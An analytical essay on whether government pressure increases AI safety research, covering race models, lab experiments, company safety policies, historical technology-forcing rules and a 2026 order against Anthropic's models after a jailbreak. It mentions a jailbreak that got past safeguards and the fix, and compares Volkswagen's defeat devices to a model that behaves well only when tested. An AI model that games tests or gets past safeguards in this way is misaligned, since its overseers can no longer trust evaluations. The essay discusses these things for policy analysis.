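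Gan probably overstates how much companies would speed up. Companies in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no money when they move computing power from serving customers to capabilities research, whereas a real developer would lose revenue. Even with the full speed-up in the model, more safety research makes the outcome safer.

### When companies might restrain themselves

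In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk does not fall as the company gets further above it. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*.

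The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing by both companies is not.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would earn more if both paced, yet each will race if it expects the other to. A modest rule might be enough here, since the government would mainly need to assure each company that the other will pace. At an effective hazard of 0.3, a rule would have to overcome a real incentive to race.

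Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. This seems to conflict with Gan's model, in which companies speed up when safety research improves, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety progress raises the speed at which companies can advance without risk, so they have less to gain by exceeding it. Companies don't choose how much safety research to fund in either model, so neither shows whether regulation would make them fund more.

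Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that companies have built but not released. If a company can see its rival's progress only after a delay, the rival can build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. This supports rules that require developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information about rivals increases the danger. They differ from Fudenberg and Koh because the two models let companies do different things with the information. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once, so news that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can punish a rival that breaks away. Frontier developers release models every few months, which fits this repeated game better. Armstrong's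 model may become more relevant if one company expects its next system to put it permanently ahead.

### Rules for developers and for their customers

Developers also bargain with businesses that adapt their models, and a safety rule can apply to either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies agree on how to share revenue. The developer then builds the AI to some level of safety, and the specialist can improve it further.

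The simplest version of the model considers only safety. Suppose, for example, that the finished product earns 2 for each unit of safety, the two companies share this equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a rule, each company adds half a unit, and the product reaches a safety level of 1.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, which it already exceeds. This rule can make the product less safe. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist would rather add all 0.9 units than lose the business.

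| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Suitable rules for both the developer and the specialist make the product safer, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Without rules, each has reason to spend on safety only what its own share of the revenue justifies, even though the other company benefits too. The law works as a commitment device because each can spend more, knowing that the other must as well. A strict rule for the specialist alone could also make the product safer, but the developer would leave the specialist with almost no profit.

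Weak rules do not backfire in every model. Tsoy models one supplier and several competing businesses that adapt its product, and finds that minimum standards for either the supplier or the businesses raise safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result partly to their simpler treatment of costs and partly to their leaving out competition between the adapting businesses.

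Competition between companies that use AI can increase spending on safety. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies. In Tsoy's model, agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, although their AI supplier may still spend too little.

This result probably does not apply to catastrophic risk, which Tsoy excludes, because preventing a rare catastrophe does not win customers from rivals. Competition may therefore reinforce a rule aimed at ordinary product errors, but a rule aimed at loss of control has to work against competitive pressure.

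### Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that companies calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do in a race. They put about 340 participants into pairs, and in each round both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each time.

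The player in front won a prize of 100, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round, but could then lose everything. That risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum faced a 30 percent risk.

The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain why the maximum mattered so little. Two players who always choose safely split the prize, but in a nine-round race, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it under the highest maximum.

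Once these predictions had failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The most consistent was that players tended to choose unsafe development just after their rival did. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, being ahead made unsafe choices significantly less likely only when both players had just played safely and the researchers accounted for each player's first move. Even then, the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). A new experiment, with these patterns predicted in advance, would be a better test.

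In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also varied much more from one another than copies of the same model did.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat like the people who fell behind. It chose unsafe development in 20 percent of decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Models also may not understand the game. A small model that Pham and colleagues tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but could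 work out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time. These results are a poor guide to how companies would behave, and may be more useful to people who want to simulate companies with AI.

Even the experiment with people leaves out most of what matters for regulation. The game makes safe development slower and gives players no way to speed it up through research, so it cannot show whether competition reduces alignment research. Only the winner bears the risk, whereas a real catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. Participants play for small stakes and have no investors or regulators. The tendency to copy an unsafe rival is the finding most likely to apply to real developers, since it does not depend on the exact payoffs. However, company boards may respond differently from individuals at a computer.

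### Do companies relax their policies when rivals do?

Company safety policies are a more realistic test of the race models. If the models are broadly right, we would expect developers to hesitate to promise precautions that their rivals do not take.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. When it announced the new version that April, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation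 of how it manages the most serious risks. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, but it is not evidence that a rival has ever led OpenAI to do so.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call that version the policy's most significant update yet. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

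According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It has made some commitments to follow the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a company holds back as long as it sees its rival holding back.

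The revision supports the race models only in part. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. A company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise could also blame competition whether or not it was the real cause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and describes competitive pressure as an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one.

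Competition may also have helped safety policies spread. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. It also says that policy led it to build better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. This is evidence that a public commitment can increase safety work without a law, although it comes from the company itself and concerns a misuse safeguard rather than alignment work. Anthropic's new policy includes plans for systematic alignment assessments of Claude, but these are among the public goals that the company says are not hard commitments.

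## What happened when governments demanded unsolved technology from other industries?

Laws on frontier AI are too recent to show how companies respond over decades, but governments have used technology-forcing rules on other industries. These rules set legal standards that companies cannot meet with existing technology, so that industry will develop what is missing. Equitable Growth (2016), a US economic research organisation, describes the Clean Air Act of 1970 as probably the most famous example in US history.

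### Car emissions and the catalytic converter

In the 1960s, California and then the federal government set mild limits on car emissions. Carmakers met California's by modifying their engines. But the 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models by 1976. Lawmakers knew the technology did not exist, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association for makers of emission controls. Most of them thought only a legal requirement would get the industry to develop it. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

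The Act did contain a safety valve. As Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, explains, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them. One condition was that neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other evidence had shown the technology to be available. Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester all applied in the spring of 1972. After three weeks of public hearings, the head of the EPA refused all five. While Detroit was calling the 1975 standards impossible, two small Japanese carmakers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), met them in EPA tests, as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader pointed out in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*

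The industry still got more time. In 1973, regulators set intermediate standards for 1975 cars. In 1977, Congress postponed the full cut in unburned fuel to 1980 and the other two cuts to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

But even the intermediate standards were strict enough to make carmakers change their cars. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed catalytic converters in 1975. These turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Around 1981, carmakers moved to three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the EPA required cars with converters to use unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalyst. Thirty years after the Act, new cars had equipment that could remove more than 95 percent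 of all three pollutants.

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) examines whether the law increased research, using 2,098 US patents on car emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. It measures how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the emission equipment on each new car. Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two most demanding laws, and the link was stronger in the first period. A general rise in car patents did not explain the pattern.

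Patenting fell from the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, when governments began to tighten the standards again. Companies may have lost interest once Congress gave them more time. They may also have needed less research, because Lee and colleagues think the industry had possibly developed the three-way converter by the mid-1970s and was struggling to perfect it.

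This is good evidence that the law mattered, but it does not show exactly how much. Foreign companies that sold cars in the United States had to meet the same standards, so the study has no comparison group of carmakers unaffected by the law. The cost of the equipment is also an imperfect measure of what the government demanded, because it depends partly on what companies managed to invent.

The law affected the direction of research as well as its volume. Carmakers had wanted to keep modifying their engines, but Lee and colleagues conclude that the strict limits, above all on nitrogen oxides, forced them to turn to catalysts. The standard limited what could come out of the exhaust without prescribing a technology, and companies tried several ways to meet it. Honda built a cleaner-burning engine, Chrysler tried engines that burned less fuel with more air, and Ford and General Motors designed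 different kinds of converter. Suppliers of parts and catalysts also patented more, although the law did not regulate them directly. In the published version of the study, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) add that US companies became more innovative than their foreign rivals, but only for a while.

General Motors and Ford invested heavily, whereas Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act. *Regulator credibility* attributes this suggestion to the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who studied the case in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005).

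### How carmakers escaped the airbag rule

The US government made a second demand of the same carmakers at almost the same time. In 1970 only 25 to 30 percent of motorists were known to wear seat belts, so safety regulators wanted cars to protect people who took no action themselves. They required this protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the two demands close to an ideal natural experiment because the same industry faced and fiercely opposed both.

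The airbag rule had a clear test. Regulators would crash a car into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour and check whether a dummy in the seat suffered certain injuries. Carmakers had introduced airbag systems by 1973, two years before catalytic converters. But the safety programme progressed unevenly, and airbags became compulsory in new cars only in the late 1990s.

Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to who could grant a delay. As Lee and colleagues summarise their argument, the EPA needed an act of Congress to move its deadlines, apart from the one-year suspension, while the safety agency could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from pressuring the safety agency. They could also challenge its rules in court before the rules took effect, and Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe "devastating losses" for the agency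 in such cases. Courts were more favourable to recalls of defective cars, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing new rules and relied on recalls instead.

Lee and colleagues doubt that politics is the whole explanation. A company that can introduce an airbag system may not have solved the engineering problems of fitting one to every car, especially when it has to develop the parts with its suppliers. Both explanations could be true, since a company with a real technical problem also has a better argument for delay. An AI regulator would have trouble distinguishing a developer that cannot meet an alignment standard from one that would prefer not to pay for it.

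### Ozone and the search for substitutes

The ozone treaties provide stronger evidence, because researchers can compare the chemicals the treaties affected with similar ones they did not. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry used CFCs in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban.

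*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) measured research on substitutes by searching the text of US patents and scientific articles for the names of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates. The search was difficult because one of the molecules has 39 other names. It found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

A rise after 1987 could reflect a boom in chemistry, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with chemicals that the treaty did not affect. She used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the trends most similar to those of the substitutes before 1987, then compared how the two groups changed. For example, if patents naming a typical substitute had risen by 25 a year and patents naming a typical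 comparison chemical by 4, the method would attribute the difference of 21 patents a year to the treaty.

| Method | Extra patents | Extra articles |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute compared with similar chemicals | about 390% | about 580% |
| All 14 substitutes combined, compared with a weighted mix of chemicals | 135% | 177% |

The larger estimates count a patent once for every substitute it mentions, and about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. The smaller estimates count each patent once and are probably safer to rely on. Even by these estimates, research more than doubled. They measure the combined effect of the 1987 signing, the later amendments and the national laws that carried out the treaty.

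Dugoua found that patents on substitutes increased gradually after the treaty was signed. This is evidence against some historians' view that companies supported the treaty because they already had substitutes. Companies hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them in the months after the signing, before a rival did. Consumer pressure also seems an unlikely cause, because patents increased for molecules with purely industrial uses, such as cleaning precision parts. Of the 566 companies that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and they produced 43 percent of the patents.

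Companies researched substitutes for CFCs only when they expected a binding rule that they could not satisfy cheaply. Several manufacturers began this research in the late 1970s, before the treaty, but stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and a new US administration that opposed regulation had made a ban look unlikely. The 1978 US ban on CFCs in most spray cans had led to little research, because companies could switch to pump sprays.

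The treaty also protected companies that complied from rivals that did not. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and threatened to ban imports of their products made with CFCs. This addresses the problem in the race models, where a company that slows down alone loses to competitors.

Dugoua argues that the modest first target made the later ban possible. Companies developed substitutes to meet the target, which lowered the expected cost of giving up CFCs and allowed governments to agree to go further. Supporters of AI regulation might reasonably hope that a weak but binding alignment standard would likewise lead to research that makes a stricter one affordable.

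### A carbon price and the cheap way to comply

The European Union began charging for carbon emissions in 2005. Its carbon market covers about 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. They must hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade permits with one another. The market requires no new technology, but officials hoped the price of permits would encourage companies to invent some.

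The rules apply to individual plants above a certain size, such as steelworks that can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. Two nearly identical companies can therefore face different rules because one owns a slightly larger plant. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this difference to match 3,428 regulated companies with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same countries and industries. The matched companies also had similar ages, sales and patent records before 2005.

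The regulated companies filed 316 low-carbon patents from 2005 to 2009, and the comparison suggests they would have filed 232 without the carbon market. That is an increase of 36 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 69 percent. Their other patents rose by about 2 percent, so the new research does not seem to have displaced existing work.

Across all 5,568 regulated companies in the data, the estimated increase is only 9 percent. These companies file a small share of Europe's patents, so the carbon market raised the total number of low-carbon patents by less than 1 percent. That was about 2 percent of the rapid increase in such patents at the time.

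Comparing regulated companies with all the others, without matching them, would have produced an estimate of 585 extra patents due to the market instead of 183. Estimates of how AI laws affect safety research could easily contain a similar error, because there are too few frontier developers to match in this way.

The effect was small partly because power companies could reduce emissions without any research, by running their gas plants more and their coal plants less. This probably accounted for most of the early reductions. Permits were also cheap, at around €10 a tonne on average. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no clear effect on about 12,000 other companies that were likely to supply or buy low-carbon technology, whereas the Clean Air Act had prompted suppliers as well as carmakers to work on new technology. An AI developer that could satisfy a regulator with a better filter on its chatbot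 might likewise avoid harder research.

### When rules reduce innovation

Rules can also discourage research. In France, a company that employs 50 people must set up a works council with a minimum budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than their size would predict. These companies also increased their patenting less than others when demand for their exports grew. Innovation helps a company grow, and growth would have brought these obligations.

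Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the French economy by 5.7 percent, equivalent to cutting annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. This figure depends on their economic model, while the dip below 50 employees appears directly in the data. The rules discouraged only small improvements. A company near the threshold had little reason to make a minor invention that would push it just over, but a major one could still be worth the cost.

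French labour law does not require firms to invent anything, so it is weak evidence of how an alignment standard would affect alignment research. It is more relevant to the design of AI laws that apply only to developers above a certain size. A developer just below the threshold might limit its growth to avoid the obligations, and could cut its safety research along with everything else. This matters less for the largest developers, which are far above any likely threshold.

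### How far the comparison extends to alignment

These cases support the weak form of the claim, that state pressure increases the research a government wants. Strict rules on cars and CFCs coincided with large increases in research, and the mild carbon price with a smaller one. But catalytic converters and CFC substitutes are famous partly because they worked, so we can't infer from these few cases how often such demands succeed. The strong form of the claim also depends on how closely alignment resembles the problems that industry solved.

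| | Car emissions | CFCs | Carbon market | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone measure success? | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, in tonnes produced and traded | Yes, in tonnes emitted | Partly, with tests that may miss serious faults |
| Was there a partial solution? | Engine changes | Molecules known since the 1930s | Burning gas instead of coal | Training methods that work fairly well on current models |
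| Could companies leave? | Only by giving up US sales | Hardly, because of trade restrictions | Power stations could not easily move | They could move research and training, but would still need customers |
| Was failure reversible? | Largely, since regulators could try again | Slowly, as the ozone layer can recover | Only partly, since carbon dioxide persists | For current systems mostly yes, for a loss of control perhaps not |

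A regulator can measure a car's emissions with a probe in the exhaust pipe, and the carmaker cannot dispute what the result means. Measuring compliance was therefore the easiest condition for a regulatory threat to meet in these cases, but it is the hardest for alignment because no comparable instrument exists.

Companies have still cheated on good measurements. Volkswagen installed devices to pass emissions tests, as Srinivasan notes in a paper on the car industry. Software in the cars detected the conditions of an official test and reduced emissions during it, but the cars polluted far more on the road. This closely resembles a misaligned model that behaves well when it detects a test, except that people designed Volkswagen's deception, whereas a model might deceive its own developer too. Testers could expose Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would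 be to monitor models in real use, but a model might misbehave only in rare situations or in work that people cannot check.

Chemists had a partial solution to replacing CFCs in 1987, because they already knew that a good substitute would have a similar structure with less chlorine. Companies still had to learn whether the candidates were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt equipment to them. Carmakers had less knowledge to start from in 1970, though Honda soon showed that the 1975 emissions standards were achievable. Its success helped regulators because it made it hard for other carmakers to claim that the standards were impossible to meet.

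Developers also have partial solutions for alignment, namely the training methods they use on current models. A government could demand that they extend and improve these methods, and the ozone case suggests this might produce a lot of research. But while halving a car's pollution gets halfway to a clean car, a method that halves the misbehaviour of today's models may not work at all on much more capable ones. Nobody has yet shown that an alignment standard for those models is achievable, so it would be harder to contradict a developer that called it impossible.

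Carmakers could not escape the Clean Air Act by moving production abroad, because it covered every new car sold in the United States. They would have had to give up one of the world's largest markets. A rule on the sale of AI systems would give a government similar power over a company that needs its customers. But an AI system can harm people in countries where it isn't sold, whereas exhaust does most of its harm where people drive the car. A developer could also train a dangerous model abroad and use it internally without selling it. An agreement between the main AI-producing countries could reduce this problem. The Montreal Protocol reduced a similar one by restricting trade with countries outside it.

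Governments were able to correct their early standards for car emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals. When the 1975 emissions deadline was postponed, Americans breathed dirtier air for longer, and some of the damage to their health was permanent. But Congress set new dates, which the industry eventually met. The first ozone target was too weak, and governments tightened it over five years. Most failures of current AI systems can also be corrected, because a developer can withdraw a model and retrain it. If people permanently lost control of a more capable system, regulators would have no chance to amend the standard.

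Gradual tightening could still work if the strict standards took effect before dangerous systems were built. This was easier with cars and refrigerators because the problem stayed much the same while engineers worked on it, so a six-year delay gave them six more years to solve it. The same delay would give AI developers more time for alignment research, but they would also keep building more capable models, and a method that met the old standard might no longer be enough.

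## What have developers done when ordered to withdraw an AI system?

When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes. By comparison, the Clean Air Act gave carmakers about four years to develop cleaner cars. An order like the one to Anthropic leaves little time for research, and how the company uses that time depends on what officials ask for.

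### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

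Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

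The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order therefore had the effect of a withdrawal, though it did not ban the models outright.

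The order's legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had consistently advised companies that remote use of software did not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. The threat of such orders is less believable if courts might reject them, but Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, did not sound deterred. He told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

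Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26, the department let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

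According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Like the emissions limits of 1970, this demand required technology that did not exist. But within three weeks the government settled for a repair to one flaw and a set of promises.

### What Anthropic changed

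Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. With the new classifier, Fable 5 refuses even more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

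The company also announced several other measures:

| Measure | Status in early July 2026 | Kind of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier for the reported technique | In use | Misuse safeguards |
| More refusals of harmless requests | In effect | None (a side effect of the misuse safeguards) |
| Scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | Draft published | Testing of misuse safeguards |
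| Team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock | Being set up | Misuse safeguards |
| Early government access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Promised | Testing |
| Staff and computing power for joint research with the government | Promised, without figures | Mainly security and testing |

Anthropic published the draft scale to invite criticism from other companies, researchers and governments. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

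The scale should help developers decide which flaws to fix first, and could also protect them from another sudden order. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, so this jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* thought an agreed scale might have prevented the export controls.

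The technical work Anthropic documented was on misuse safeguards and ways of testing them. A better filter makes it harder for users to get dangerous help from Fable 5, but it does not change the model's goals or help anyone check them. It also would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later that summer, because they happened during security exercises for which evaluators had switched off the misuse safeguards.

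The joint research with the government could eventually include alignment, although Anthropic described it as work on AI security and evaluation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he used the word "alignment" to mean alignment with US interests, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

### Would Anthropic have done this work anyway?

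The order very probably determined when Anthropic trained the new classifier. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have trained one without the order, because the two sides disagree about how the company first responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says that Anthropic initially refused to do anything because it did not consider the jailbreak a real issue. A source close to the company denies that it refused.

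If the administration's account is right, the order led Anthropic to make a fix that it would otherwise have made later or not at all. But the fix would then look more like compliance work, since Anthropic did not think the flaw was dangerous. The company had some evidence for this view. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

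Much of the work on Fable 5's safeguards came before the order. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. They did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of dangerous requests. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that even earlier, by January, Anthropic's defences had for the first time withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak.

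The order can't have caused work done before it, but the prospect of an order might have. According to Axios, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had also been discussing policy on powerful models with several agencies since April. But it had a strong commercial reason to improve the safeguards too, because it considered the underlying model too dangerous to sell to the public without them. The public evidence does not show how much the government pressure and the commercial motive each mattered.

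Doubling the staff increased work on misuse safeguards. But Anthropic did not name the teams that lost people, so it is unclear whether safety research grew overall or whether alignment research shrank.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary of their verdict is accurate, the government ordered the withdrawal of a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, and the new classifier made a small improvement to a system that was already good.

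### Lobbying and political motives

Anthropic also tried to change officials' minds. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), it spent nearly $2 million on lobbying from April to June, on topics that included export controls and AI safety standards. It spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. That means it spent at least $1.5 million from January to March, so its lobbying had increased well before the order.

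Lobbying and research overlapped in this case, although the simple model of permission treats them as separate. Anthropic's delegation to Washington included senior technical staff, who could explain the evidence about the jailbreak and discuss fixes. Persuading officials that a flaw is minor can bring a product back without making it safer, but if the flaw really is minor, it can also save researchers from wasting time on it.

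Some observers thought the order had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and EFF, a digital rights group, called the export controls another step in the administration's "war on Anthropic". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied any link to earlier disputes. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

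Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been another reason for the export controls, but *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this explanation to one anonymous source. The reasons for lifting the controls are also uncertain. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would catch up, but notes that these are outside interpretations.

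The lesson for other developers depends on why officials really acted. If the jailbreak was the reason, developers have reason to invest in better safeguards. If officials were worried about Chinese access, checking customers more carefully would help more. If the problem was mainly bad relations, the easiest solution would be better diplomacy. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, since perfect safeguards may be impossible, the answer might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

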